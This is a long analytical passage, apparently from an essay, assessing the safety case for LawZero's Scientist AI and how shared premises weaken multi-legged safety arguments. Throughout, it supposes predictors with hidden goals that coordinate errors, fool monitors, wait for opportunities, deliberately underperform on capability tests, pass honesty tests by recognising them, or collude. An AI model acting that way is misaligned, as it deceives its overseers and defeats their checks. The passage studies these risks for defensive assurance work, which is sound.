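Here d is roughly the number of queries the predictor can answer, and Ψ measures how quickly dangerous predictors become rarer as d grows. N is the number of patterns of error that would sustain the harm. K_init accounts for the possibility that random initialisation might favour those patterns, and K_train accounts for features of training that might happen to select them. Bengio and colleagues expect the last term to be much larger than the other three.

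In the simplest version, a predictor's error points in a random direction in d dimensions, of which m matter for the harm. On average a fraction m/d of the squared error falls in the harmful dimensions, and the predictor is dangerous only if the fraction reaches some higher level v. The chance of this is at most

exp(−(d/2) × [v ln(v/b) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − b))]), where b = m/d.

If there are a million dimensions, of which 10,000 matter, and v is 0.1, the average fraction is 0.01 and the exponent is about −72,000. Even if the other three terms add 20,000 to the exponent, the dangerous share is below 10⁻²²⁰⁰⁰.

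Now suppose that errors don't spread evenly and that the average fraction in the harmful dimensions is 0.09. As a rough illustration, putting that average into the same formula gives an exponent of about −300. The other terms outweigh it, so the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that the exponent can collapse in this way if harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss barely changes. A mechanism that shifts thousands of answers together while reducing accuracy only slightly could have this effect. In the example where one predictor in a billion has such a mechanism, the total exponent can't be lower than about −20.7 at the start of training, however large d is.

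### Inner optimizers and latent knowledge

An inner optimizer is a part of a trained network that searches for outputs that serve some objective, which may differ from the one used in training. Training might favour an inner optimizer even without rewarding any consequences of predictions, because a search process could make predictions more accurate, for instance by finding useful lines of reasoning. Its objective could agree with accuracy on the training data but not on some queries after deployment.

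Bengio and colleagues say the remaining concern is an optimizer in the network's weights that produces generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue that it would either reveal itself in explanations that people can audit or have to keep up a coordinated pattern of errors, which would raise the loss. They expect such patterns to be rare.

The loss may not rise by much, though. Suppose training covers a billion equally weighted queries, and the predictor reports 1.5% where the posterior gives 2% on 10,000 of them. Under ordinary log loss, each of these answers adds an expected loss of about 0.0008, so the average loss across all queries rises by about eight billionths. Bengio and colleagues require training to give queries about harm a minimum weight, which helps, but 10,000 answers could still be a tiny fraction of those queries. They accept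 that localised errors can leave a predictor in the same loss band. Against a careful inner optimizer, the argument therefore depends far more on rarity than on the penalty for inaccuracy.

The audit of explanations faces the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get a model to report what it internally represents as true. The Scientist AI makes some progress on this because it states its intermediate claims in ordinary language. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that if the predictor acquired unstated preferences, having to give explicit causal reasoning would make those preferences easier to discover.

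However, their design allows an untrustworthy explainer because a neutral predictor checks what it proposes. If the predictor has the hidden goal, the predictor itself needs checking. People can still read the explanation, but they can't see beliefs that are never put into words. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap but argue that the safety guarantee doesn't need a full solution to ELK, because an optimizer that uses such beliefs to cause harm still has to produce the rare pattern of errors.

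In his 2025 talk, Bengio made a more limited claim about honesty. He divided answers into true, false and unknown, and argued that with enough data and computation the predictor might withhold some knowledge but wouldn't be confidently wrong. People could then refuse any action whose safety was unknown. This would be enough for a guardrail if training got close to its ideal. But the guardrail releases an answer when the predictor is confident that the answer adds little risk, and a dangerous predictor is confident of this when it shouldn't be.

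Bengio also said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of the predictor's latent statements would drift, so that "this is harmful" might come to mean something slightly different. He suggested testing whether such statements have the same meaning in the predictor as in an ordinary language model. The 2026 paper adds that isolated drift would do little damage, because a predictor would become dangerous only if drift coordinated many errors in the same harmful direction.

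### Small risks that add up

Even an honest predictor could cause harm through answers that each pass the guardrail. Suppose α is 0.01, and the scaffold releases 1,000 answers that each add 0.009 to the log-odds of harm. If these increases are additive, they total 9, which multiplies the odds by about 8,100. A background risk of one in a million would then become about 0.8%.

Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the honest posterior's own guarded deployment stays within the limit, or a(P_n) ≤ A_safe. They say that the designers of a real system must check this assumption or accept it as a premise, since the rule for single answers doesn't imply it. They propose a risk budget as one solution. If A_safe is 1 and the scaffold will release at most 1,000 answers, each answer may add up to 0.001, again provided that the total is the sum of what each answer adds.

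Two answers can each be harmless but dangerous together, as with the half-messages in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example. The guardrail is more likely to detect this if the scaffold includes earlier answers in the context c. The designers of each system would still need to show how the risk from single answers relates to the risk of the whole deployment, because the paper leaves this open.

### Trying to prove the argument wrong

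Bengio and colleagues suggest a way to test whether dangerous predictors are as rare as they claim. Researchers would train many predictors from independent random starting points, record their losses, and have red teams look for dangerous predictors in the loss bands where training tends to end up. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though finding none wouldn't prove it.

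If 100 complete training runs produce no dangerous predictor, researchers can be 95% confident that the chance per run is below about 3%. But to show by sampling alone that R_shell is below one in a billion, they would need about three billion random samples from each relevant band, and ordinary random initialisation would essentially never produce a sample with low loss. Bengio and colleagues mention methods from statistical physics that might explore such bands more efficiently.

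A deliberate search has the opposite weakness, because it can find dangerous predictors even if they are extremely rare. Researchers would have to estimate how much of the band these predictors occupy before concluding that R_shell is large. They would also need a way to recognise a dangerous predictor. The definition compares a predictor's deployment with the honest posterior, which nobody can compute exactly, and the predictor's own estimates of harm can't establish whether it is dangerous.

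A more practical test of C_bad would be to plant various harmful patterns in small predictors, match these with harmless predictors of equal loss, and check whether gradients or other features of training distinguish the two groups. If they do, training could favour dangerous predictors by accident. Bengio and colleagues propose a diagnostic of this kind. It would show only what happens with the planted patterns, but it addresses the premise that matters most if R_shell is not astronomically small.

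### When the guardrail protects against another system

By early October 2026, few people seem to have responded to the theorem in print. Lu and Bengio describe the Scientist AI and wider system-level controls as complementary, but Bengio also co-wrote the earlier paper containing the theorem, and the later paper doesn't test the theorem's premises. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum essay, criticizes the general approach rather than the proof, raising the concern that the design would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI.

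In Bengio's interview with 80,000 Hours, the interviewer said that Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos, and asked why a company that didn't trust a model would trust it to watch itself. He thought a Scientist AI would at least be an independent judge because LawZero would build it very differently. Bengio agreed completely. Bengio had earlier compared a dishonest monitor to a prison guard who can be corrupted.

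The same reasoning applies to a Scientist AI that checks its own answers. A developer who relies on this check must already know that training made the predictor honest. The guardrail can be an independent safeguard when it monitors another company's agent, because a hidden goal in the agent doesn't imply one in the predictor. The developer could instead have a differently trained system estimate harm, but she would need a new argument for the pair, because the theorem covers a single predictor that both answers questions and estimates harm.

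An agent from another company can look for actions that the guardrail misjudges. In the interview, Bengio called the completely adversarial case "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect and an opponent can always find a way around it. His long-term plan is to train the agent and its guardrail together as one neural network, and to keep the agent from exploiting questions on which the guardrail is unsure. This could prevent the agent from learning to exploit the guardrail's accidental errors, but one hidden goal in the shared network could corrupt both the agent and the guardrail.

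## Premises shared by several legs, including trusted human readers

When an agent and its guardrail share a neural network, the design shows their common weakness. The arguments for two safeguards can also share a weakness, even if the safeguards have no parts in common. The developer might justify her output limit by counting bits and her monitor by testing it, yet assume in both cases that people will respond sensibly to what they read. This is a shared premise, an assumption that two or more legs depend on. If it is false, it weakens all of them.

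### Two legs with linked assumptions

Bloomfield and Littlewood worked out how much a second leg adds if the assumptions behind both legs are in doubt. They reuse the pessimistic calculation from their example with 4,603 demands, but with a larger doubt of α = 0.1 from the evidence and a probability p = 0.1 that the assumption is false. One leg then leaves a doubt of

α(1 − p) + p = 0.19,

which is 81% confidence. Now add a second leg of the same quality, and let r be the probability that both assumptions are false. If two sound legs count as no better than one, the doubt is

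α(1 − r) + r.

If the assumptions are independent, r is 0.01 and confidence rises to 89.1%. If r is 0.05, confidence rises to only 85.5%. If the assumptions are always false together, r is 0.1 and confidence stays at 81%, so the second leg adds nothing.

Bloomfield and Littlewood think the two assumptions are unlikely to be independent. An assessor who discovers that one was false has learned that she understood the system less well than she thought, which should also lower her confidence in the other. They cite the worldwide physics community, which remained overconfident about the values of physical constants for more than a century despite repeated experiments and peer review.

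*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) presents a fuller model, in which a testing leg and a proof leg both support the claim that a safety system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. In the testing leg, the system runs through thousands of test cases, and a test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output was right, reports no failures. In the proof leg, a verifier shows that the program meets its specification. The oracle and the specification could each be wrong. The model pessimistically assumes that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that any program passes verification against a wrong specification.

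Errors in the specification and the oracle are probably linked, because one misunderstanding of what the system should do can cause both. In one example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the verifier makes no mistakes if the specification is right. The two legs together leave a doubt of 0.00022 if the oracle is right whenever the specification is wrong, but 0.098, about 450 times as much, if the oracle is wrong in all of those cases.

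With less extreme beliefs, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and the two together leave 0.045. This is a worthwhile improvement, although multiplying 0.12 by 0.12 would have given 0.014.

### When good news lowers confidence

In the same model, adding a second piece of evidence can lower an expert's confidence in the claim, even when each piece supports it separately. Suppose she starts with 80% confidence. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would alone raise it to 99.96%. With both, her confidence is 96.7%, so adding the proof to the tests increases her doubt from about 0.04% to 3.3%.

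The expert in this example thinks perfect programs are very rare, about one in a hundred even when the specification is right. A proof should therefore seldom succeed against a correct specification, but it always succeeds against a wrong one. A successful proof is thus a reason to suspect the specification, and her probability that it is wrong rises from 0.03% to nearly 4%. She also believes the oracle is almost always wrong when the specification is, so the clean test results do little to reassure her.

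Littlewood and Wright admit that some of these beliefs look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would ever be in this situation. They also found no case in which adding good test results to a successful proof lowered confidence. Still, the example shows why an assessor has to consider what a leg's success implies about the assumptions behind the other legs, as well as whether that leg would be convincing alone.

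### Listing premises and marking repeats

*Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025), a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, begins with a simpler example. After a company had issued a safety case, someone discovered that a test instrument had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used it, in many parts of the argument. Safety cases are usually drawn as trees, with claims branching down to evidence, and a tree cannot link pieces of evidence on separate branches.

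Their remedy is to tag each piece of evidence with the people and equipment behind it, then search for repeats. They tried this on a train control system's safety case, which had 42 pieces of evidence. Their program flagged that an approver called Jane Green had accepted a 29-page report less than three hours after its submission. It then searched for her other approvals and found that she had signed almost all the verification reports. Doubting her approvals cut confidence in the top-level claim by 67.68%. That figure is imprecise because Hobbs and colleagues treat the underlying confidence levels as rough starting points, but the drop is large enough to justify checking her work.

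The developer can do the same with assumptions by listing what must be true for each leg to hold and marking the premises that appear more than once.

| Premise | Goal-free predictor | Output limit | Monitor | Deployment rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judge correctly what they read | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Behaviour in tests resembles behaviour in use | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The scaffold's code does what its designers intended | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
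| Someone can tell a harmful answer from a harmless one | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training never rewarded answers for their effects | Yes | No | No | No |

Whether legs share a premise depends on how the premise is worded. "People are competent" would apply to almost any leg, while "the night-shift operator reads alarm 14 correctly" would apply to only one. A better way to find repeats is to take two legs at a time and look for a single event that would make both fail. This search has no natural end. Hobbs and colleagues wonder whether to include the supplier of each instrument, and then the suppliers of its components.

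A shared premise also limits how much the safeguards can achieve together. If F is the event that the premise is false, then

P(all three fallback legs fail | H) ≥ P(F | H) × P(all three fail | H, F).

Suppose that if the predictor has a hidden goal, there is a 1% chance that the premise is false, and that when it is false, all three legs fail together half the time. The probability that all three fail is then at least 0.005, or one in 200. This is at least ten times the developer's target of one in 2,000, however well the safeguards work when the premise is true.

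### The trusted reader

The first row of the table needs the most attention because it applies to all four legs. Each leg requires something slightly different from the people involved.

The capacity bound on the output holds no matter who reads the answers. But to claim that such a narrow channel can't cause a catastrophe, the developer has to assume that no permitted answer will sway its readers into doing something catastrophic. The monitor leg needs staff who can tell real alarms from false ones and act in time. The deployment rules work only if users follow them and reviewers refuse harmful requests. The goal-free claim itself depends on the judgment of researchers who read the test results, the training records and the predictor's explanations, and decided that these showed no goal.

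The developer could give these jobs to different people, but that would help less with a mistaken belief they all share than with individual carelessness. If the company has told everyone that the predictor has no goals, users will trust its numbers, monitoring staff will expect alarms to be false, and reviewers will sign off more readily.

Suppose an alarm is 20 times as likely if the predictor has a hidden goal. Someone who starts with a 10% chance of a hidden goal should raise it to 69% after the alarm. If the safety case has already persuaded them that the chance is one in 1,000, they should raise it only to 2%, and may reasonably dismiss the alarm. A convincing argument for the first leg can therefore weaken the other three, and it does the most damage if its conclusion is false.

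The researchers who assess whether the predictor has goals seem safer from its influence, since they do much of their work before anyone relies on its answers. They lose some of that protection if they ask the predictor to help interpret the evidence about itself. They could plausibly be tempted to do so, because LawZero hopes the finished system will help with AI safety research.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

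There is now good evidence that AI systems can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. It was released in June 2026, and a follow-up survey from September was added later.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. The AI systems moved people 8.2 percentage points further than random laypeople did, 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and prepared for about eight hours,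 and the top prize was £1,000.

Another experiment tested real donations by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, talking to professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

These results and a related finding about accuracy count against a leg that assumes readers can resist a persuasive system. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (correlation 0.05). The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

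However, the study doesn't test a system that returns only a probability. The AI systems could write messages of any length, and averaged 294 words per message. When the researchers limited one system to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. It was then no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points. This result partly supports limiting output, since the restriction removed the AI's advantage. It did not make the AI harmless, because the coached debaters it matched still moved people by nearly 10 points.

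The participants were also ordinary survey volunteers discussing public policy. Trained reviewers with their own information may or may not be harder to persuade. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that would do little to protect a decision a reviewer has to make the same day.

A bare probability can influence a reader without persuading her in this sense. Suppose a reviewer thinks an action has a 10% chance of causing harm and will approve it only if the chance is below 1%. The predictor reports 0.1%. If she gives the two estimates equal weight and averages their log-odds, she gets 1.04% and refuses. If she gives the predictor nine-tenths of the weight, she gets 0.16% and approves. In the second case she approves without any argument or flattery, because she trusts a system whose purpose is to supply trustworthy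 numbers.

The developer needs to assume that readers know enough from other sources to reject a dishonest probability. She shouldn't assume that probabilities won't sway them, because a probability is useful to them only if it does. The persuasion results become more relevant if she also releases the predictor's explanations, because these contain many claims in ordinary language.

### What a clean record can prove

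A long period without alarms can seem to support the goal-free claim directly. Suppose the developer starts with a 10% chance of a hidden goal. A predictor without one has a 99% chance of passing a month of monitoring with a clean record, and a predictor with one has a 90% chance, because it seldom does anything the monitor would catch. After a clean month, the chance of a hidden goal is

(0.1 × 0.90) / (0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 9.2%.

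The record has barely changed her mind. But if she assumes that only 5% of predictors with a hidden goal would pass, the answer becomes

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.6%.

The record is the same in both calculations. Almost all the apparent evidence comes from the assumed 5%, which presupposes that the monitor works well against hidden goals, as the monitor leg is supposed to establish. If she uses the clean record to support the first leg and the monitor's effectiveness to support the third, both legs depend on the same premise, which she hasn't tested in either.

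Suppose she doesn't know which pass rate is right and gives each a 50% chance. A clean month then reduces the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to 5.1%. But if there is a hidden goal, the chance that her monitor is weak rises from 50% to 95%, because a strong monitor would probably have caught something. The chance of both a hidden goal and a weak monitor therefore falls only from 5% to 4.8%. The clean month makes her more confident in the first leg but hardly reduces the danger that the two legs together were meant to cover.

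More clean months are evidence against a hidden goal only if a predictor with such a goal would have acted during them. If nine in ten such predictors behave honestly while waiting for a better opportunity, a full clean year still leaves the chance of a hidden goal at about 9%.

A good test result can even be evidence that a predictor has a hidden goal, much as the successful proof was evidence against the specification. For example, an honesty test might be so demanding that only 60% of honest predictors pass, because the rest make ordinary mistakes. A predictor with a hidden goal might recognise the test, take special care and pass 90% of the time. If the chance of a hidden goal was 10% before the test, passing raises it to about 14%.

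### AI judges in place of human readers

Since people are slow and can be persuaded, the developer might give part of the reading to a panel of other AI models, which could score the predictor's test answers and sort its alarms. But this replaces one shared premise with another, that the models on the panel don't make the same mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied a panel of ten language models acting as judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and they estimate that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula for n equally correlated judges gives nearly the same answer:

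n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

As the panel grows, this figure approaches 1/0.21, or about 4.8, so a thousand judges with that level of correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference when they ignored the shared errors but not when they accounted for them.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a panel whose majority did worse than its best single member, because redundant votes from weaker judges outweighed that member's vote. Using a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models, which are a cheaper way to score work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision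 model. The researchers tested only two decision models and couldn't tell whether the cause was shared training, an over-literal reading of the criteria or something else.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among individually accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. A more capable monitor may therefore share more of the predictor's mistakes, even if the two have different developers and base architectures.

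These studies measured ordinary errors, as Knight and Leveson did for programs. None of them involved a predictor searching for answers that its judges would misread. Even so, 3.5 effective judges are still better than one. A predictor trained by LawZero's method might also have less in common with ordinary language models than they have with each other, but no one has measured this yet.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. This is sensible for most tasks, but for hidden goals it runs into the labelling problem that Smith and colleagues describe, so the estimates again depend on a trusted human reader to label the examples.

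### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* presents a toy example of ten techniques, then applies the same kind of search to seven real ones, checking each for seven general failure modes.

Methods that fit easily into current training share most of their weaknesses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has five of the seven failure modes. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, have the same five plus collusion between AI systems.

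Two techniques can also complement each other even if each has several weaknesses. AI debate, where two systems argue before a judge, has five clear failure modes. Representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal patterns behind a model's behaviour, has two. They share only one, which is that training for good behaviour might generalise in dangerous ways.

The Scientist AI does unusually well in this comparison, with one clear failure mode and two uncertain ones. But some of its favorable ratings depend on the claim that it has no goals. The last column below applies the negation test to each entry.

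| Failure mode | Entry for the Scientist AI | If the predictor has a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Applies | Still applies |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Unclear | More serious, because the predictor can search better |
| The system pretends to share its designers' aims | Doesn't apply, because pretending requires agency | Could apply |
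| AI systems collude | Unclear | Could apply |
| Narrow training on bad behaviour spreads to other behaviour | Doesn't apply, because the training method is different | The same reason still counts |
| Checking an answer is no easier than producing it | Doesn't apply | Applies wherever people need to check its answers |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to use | Doesn't apply, because the design removes agency | Could apply |

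The paper's table and text also differ on the second entry, which the table marks as unclear and the text calls a failure mode. The text gives two reasons for concern: agency may emerge by itself in a capable enough system, and a superintelligent chatbot might manipulate people into giving it more tools.

If the goal-free claim is true, the favourable entries may well be right, and the Scientist AI would be a valuable addition to techniques that all depend on the usual training. But the entries can't support a fallback leg, because several of them would change if the claim were false, which is the one case a fallback has to cover. The comparison also leaves out monitoring and governance controls, so it provides no direct evidence about three of the developer's four legs. Its entries are the researchers' tentative judgements about whether a failure mode exists, and they don't include estimates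 of how often two techniques would fail together.

### Honesty beneath both of LawZero's arguments

Bengio and colleagues make their case for the Scientist AI with two arguments, one that the predictor will be accurate and one that deploying it will be safe. They write that the arguments "hold independently" and, in the same sentence, that both depend on honesty, meaning that the predictor approximates the Bayesian posterior. A few pages later they call the two arguments "interacting".

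These statements are compatible if "independently" means that neither argument uses the other's conclusion. That seems roughly right. The safety theorem limits how common dangerous predictors are at every level of training loss, so it doesn't need the trained predictor to be accurate. It also assumes only that training aims at an honest predictor, not that training has already produced one.

The arguments are not probabilistically independent, because both need the training data to separate what people claimed from what is true, and both need the training loss to have its minimum at the honest posterior. If these shared premises hold with probability 0.9, and each argument's own premises hold with probability 0.95, then each argument fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145. If these failures were independent, both arguments would fail about 2% of the time. Because the arguments share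 premises, both fail about 10% of the time, nearly five times as often.

The predictor might learn a slightly wrong meaning for statements about harm because it rarely sees them recorded as plain facts. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a problem of accuracy. They reply that every recorded claim also trains the predictor to estimate whether the claim is true, but that researchers must still test whether this generalises to informal subjects. The guardrail's questions to the predictor about harm use the same kind of language, so such an error would also affect the safety argument.

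Bengio and colleagues see the shared premises as an advantage, because the constraints that make the predictor accurate also penalize coordinated deception. If the premises are true, a developer doesn't have to trade accuracy for safety, and evidence for a shared premise strengthens the arguments for both. But if a shared premise is false, neither argument can serve as a backup for the other. They couldn't do so even if they shared no premises, because they support different conclusions. The developer needs both arguments to succeed, since an accurate predictor could still be dangerous and a safe one could still be too inaccurate to use.

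## Combining the legs without assuming independence

A developer who can't assume that the legs of her safety argument fail independently still has to tell a regulator how safe the predictor is. She can do this in several ways without multiplying all the failure probabilities together, but each either gives a weaker figure or requires more evidence.

### Matching the formula to the argument

In their 2025 method, Bloomfield and Rushby think of the doubt about a claim as a set of scenarios in which the claim would be false. Each subclaim removes some of that doubt. If one removes a share c₁ and another a share c₂, together they remove

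c₁ + c₂ − overlap,

where the overlap is the share that both remove. An assessor who is 49% confident in each of two subclaims would get 74% by assuming independence. The correct figure could be anywhere from 49%, if both subclaims remove the same doubts, to 98%, if they have none in common.

The right formula therefore depends on why the argument contains several subclaims. The table uses Bloomfield and Rushby's example of three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

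| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, dependence unknown | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| All are needed, independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| All are needed, each builds on those before it | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Each covers a separate part of the cases | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 |
| Each supports the claim by itself, complete overlap | largest of the three | 0.9 |
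| Each supports the claim by itself, independent doubts | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) described an earlier version of the method that treated every subclaim as necessary. Deleting a piece of evidence then raised the calculated confidence, because there was one less thing to doubt. The developer's four legs would give 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 69%, and each safeguard she added would lower the calculated confidence in her case. Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending those calculations for general use in August 2025.

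Each of the developer's legs should support her conclusion by itself, so complete overlap gives her 95% confidence and independence gives 99.995%. She may have some confidence that the legs are independent without being sure. Bloomfield and Rushby would multiply the whole result by that confidence, which gives her no credit at all if independence fails. A milder treatment lets her keep the monitor leg in that case. If she is 90% confident in independence, her remaining doubt is at most

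0.9 × 0.00005 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.005.

This estimate is a tenth of the figure for the monitor leg alone and a hundred times her original figure. Almost all of the estimate comes from her doubt about independence. To get down to 0.0001, she would have to be 99.9% confident that the legs are independent, which is very hard to justify if a hidden goal could make them fail together.

### Conservative claims from uncertain experts

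The failure probabilities usually come from expert judgement, and the experts are unsure of them. During the licensing of Sizewell B, some people seemed to reason that if they were reasonably confident of a failure rate below one in 10,000, they could safely treat one in 1,000 as the true rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out when such reasoning is justified.

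Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that the failure rate is at most y, and won't say anything more precise. The most pessimistic belief that fits this statement is that the rate is exactly y with probability 1 − x, and that the system always fails with probability x. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy.

The expert's doubt x counts in full, so it usually matters much more than y. To treat one in 1,000 as the true rate, she needs to be 99.91% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000.

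The developer's target is for all three safeguards to fail together in at most one in 2,000 of the cases with a hidden goal. If she is 90% confident that they meet it, then x is 0.1, y is 0.0005, and the conservative figure is about 0.1, or one in ten. To get a conservative figure of one in 2,000, she could claim a stricter rate of one in 10,000, but she would need 99.96% confidence in that claim.

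Trials without a failure lower the conservative figure quickly. If an expert is 99% confident in a rate of at most 0.0005, the figure is 0.010495 before any trials and 0.000573 after 50 trials without a failure, since a very unreliable system would probably have failed by then. Under the same formula, the developer's goal seems modest. If she starts 90% confident that the joint failure rate is at most one in 10,000, about 100 trials without a joint failure would bring her conservative figure below one in 2,000.

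However, Bishop and colleagues require the trials to represent real use and the test oracle to recognise every failure. In each trial, a predictor with the kind of hidden goal that training might produce would have to make a real attempt to get past the safeguards. Nobody knows how to obtain a representative sample of such predictors.

The conservative figure also can't fall below y unless the expert assigns some probability to there being no faults. Bishop and colleagues think experts may find this easier to defend than a tiny failure rate. An expert can point to a simple function, a simple design and formal verification as reasons to think the builders got everything right. She could reasonably make this argument about a few lines of code that round an answer to one of four values, but not about a monitor that has to recognise every dangerous answer.

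### Separating the two branches

Bloomfield and Rushby also give a formula that allows for the chance that the main argument is wrong. If p is the probability that it is right, the overall risk is

R = p × R(if right) + (1 − p) × R(if wrong).

For the developer, the main argument is the goal-free claim, so p is 0.9. If the claim is wrong, her three safeguards all fail with probability 0.24, using the conditional probabilities from the earlier example. The hidden-goal branch therefore contributes

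0.1 × 0.24 = 0.024.

If the claim is right, the danger comes from honest errors. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the predictor makes a hazardous honest error while in service, and that the safeguards all miss such an error with probability 0.0001. The honest-error branch contributes

0.9 × 0.02 × 0.0001 = 0.0000018.

The total is 0.0240018, and 99.99% of it comes from the hidden-goal branch. The next table changes one input at a time.

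| Change | Hidden-goal branch | Honest-error branch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.024 | 0.0000018 | 0.0240018 |
| Monitor misses a tenth as many honest errors | 0.024 | 0.00000018 | 0.02400018 |
| Safeguards jointly miss 100 times as many honest errors | 0.024 | 0.00018 | 0.02418 |
| Half the chance of a hidden goal | 0.012 | 0.0000019 | 0.0120019 |
| Half the chance of joint failure given a hidden goal | 0.012 | 0.0000018 | 0.0120018 |

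A tenfold better monitor would look impressive in a test report but barely change the total. Halving the chance of a hidden goal would nearly halve the total, but the developer may have no test that shows she has done so. She could easily end up putting most of her effort into the branch she can measure.

Common causes of honest error matter little here too. Even if they made the safeguards jointly miss 100 times as many honest errors, as in the third row, the honest-error branch would still be less than 1% of the total. The experiments on separately written programs provide evidence about this kind of dependence, but nobody has comparable data for the 0.24.

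These inputs are invented, but the imbalance between the branches doesn't depend on their exact values. With the other inputs unchanged, the honest-error branch would be larger only if all the safeguards failed together in fewer than about one in 55,000 cases with a hidden goal, or if the chance of a hidden goal were below about one in 120,000.

The two-branch calculation is an example of Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for subclaims that cover separate parts of the cases. Expressed as confidence, it gives

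0.9 × 0.999998 + 0.1 × 0.76 ≈ 97.6%.

A regulator who saw only the 97.6% wouldn't know that the developer is just 76% confident that at least one safeguard would hold against a hidden goal. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, raised a similar concern that several methods of calculating confidence can give a high overall figure to an argument with nineteen strong subclaims and one very weak one. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that in their method, people first judge whether each subclaim is true, and a very weak one would not pass. By that standard, a subclaim with 76% confidence probably shouldn't pass either when the possible harm is catastrophic. The developer should therefore report both branches along with the total.

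The Scientist AI needs a separate argument for honest errors as well, because the guarantee that Bengio and colleagues offer doesn't cover uncoordinated ones.

### Is this too pessimistic?

Critics can reasonably worry that worst-case assumptions would deny fallback legs all credit. If an assessor always assumes that a hidden goal defeats every safeguard, the developer gains nothing by building them and could save money by submitting the goal-free leg alone. That would be a bad incentive because, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* argues in defence of using several layers, a single technique is unlikely to be reliable enough to rule out a catastrophe. Worst-case reasoning also has no obvious stopping point, since one can always imagine a predictor clever enough to get past the next safeguard.

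The two-branch calculation doesn't go that far. Without any safeguards, the total would be

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118,

so the safeguards reduce it by about four-fifths. Even if they always failed against a hidden goal, they would still reduce it to about 0.1 by catching honest errors. For those errors alone, they lower the risk from 0.018 to 0.0000018, which is a factor of 10,000. A developer who expects her predictor to be honest has a very good reason to build them.

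The safeguards also earn credit against predictors that have a hidden goal but are too weak, or know too little about the safeguards, to search well. Suppose 60% of predictors with a hidden goal are like this, and the safeguards all fail against them 2% of the time. If the safeguards fail 57% of the time against the rest, the average is

0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.57 = 0.24.

The average of 0.24 is therefore compatible with safeguards that nearly always stop a weak predictor. If the developer could show that 90% of predictors with a hidden goal would be weak, the average would fall to 0.075 and the branch's contribution to 0.0075, less than a third of its earlier value.

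Showing this is difficult, though. Google DeepMind has made an inability argument of this kind, that a model is safe because it lacks the stealth and situational awareness it would need to cause harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports an assessment of the evidence for that argument. The evidence came from proxy tasks, which stand in for what the model would have to do in real use, and gave only weak support to the key claims that the model lacks the relevant abilities in deployment. A predictor with a hidden goal might also do badly on such tasks deliberately. The developer also can't reuse old evidence of inability for a more capable predictor.

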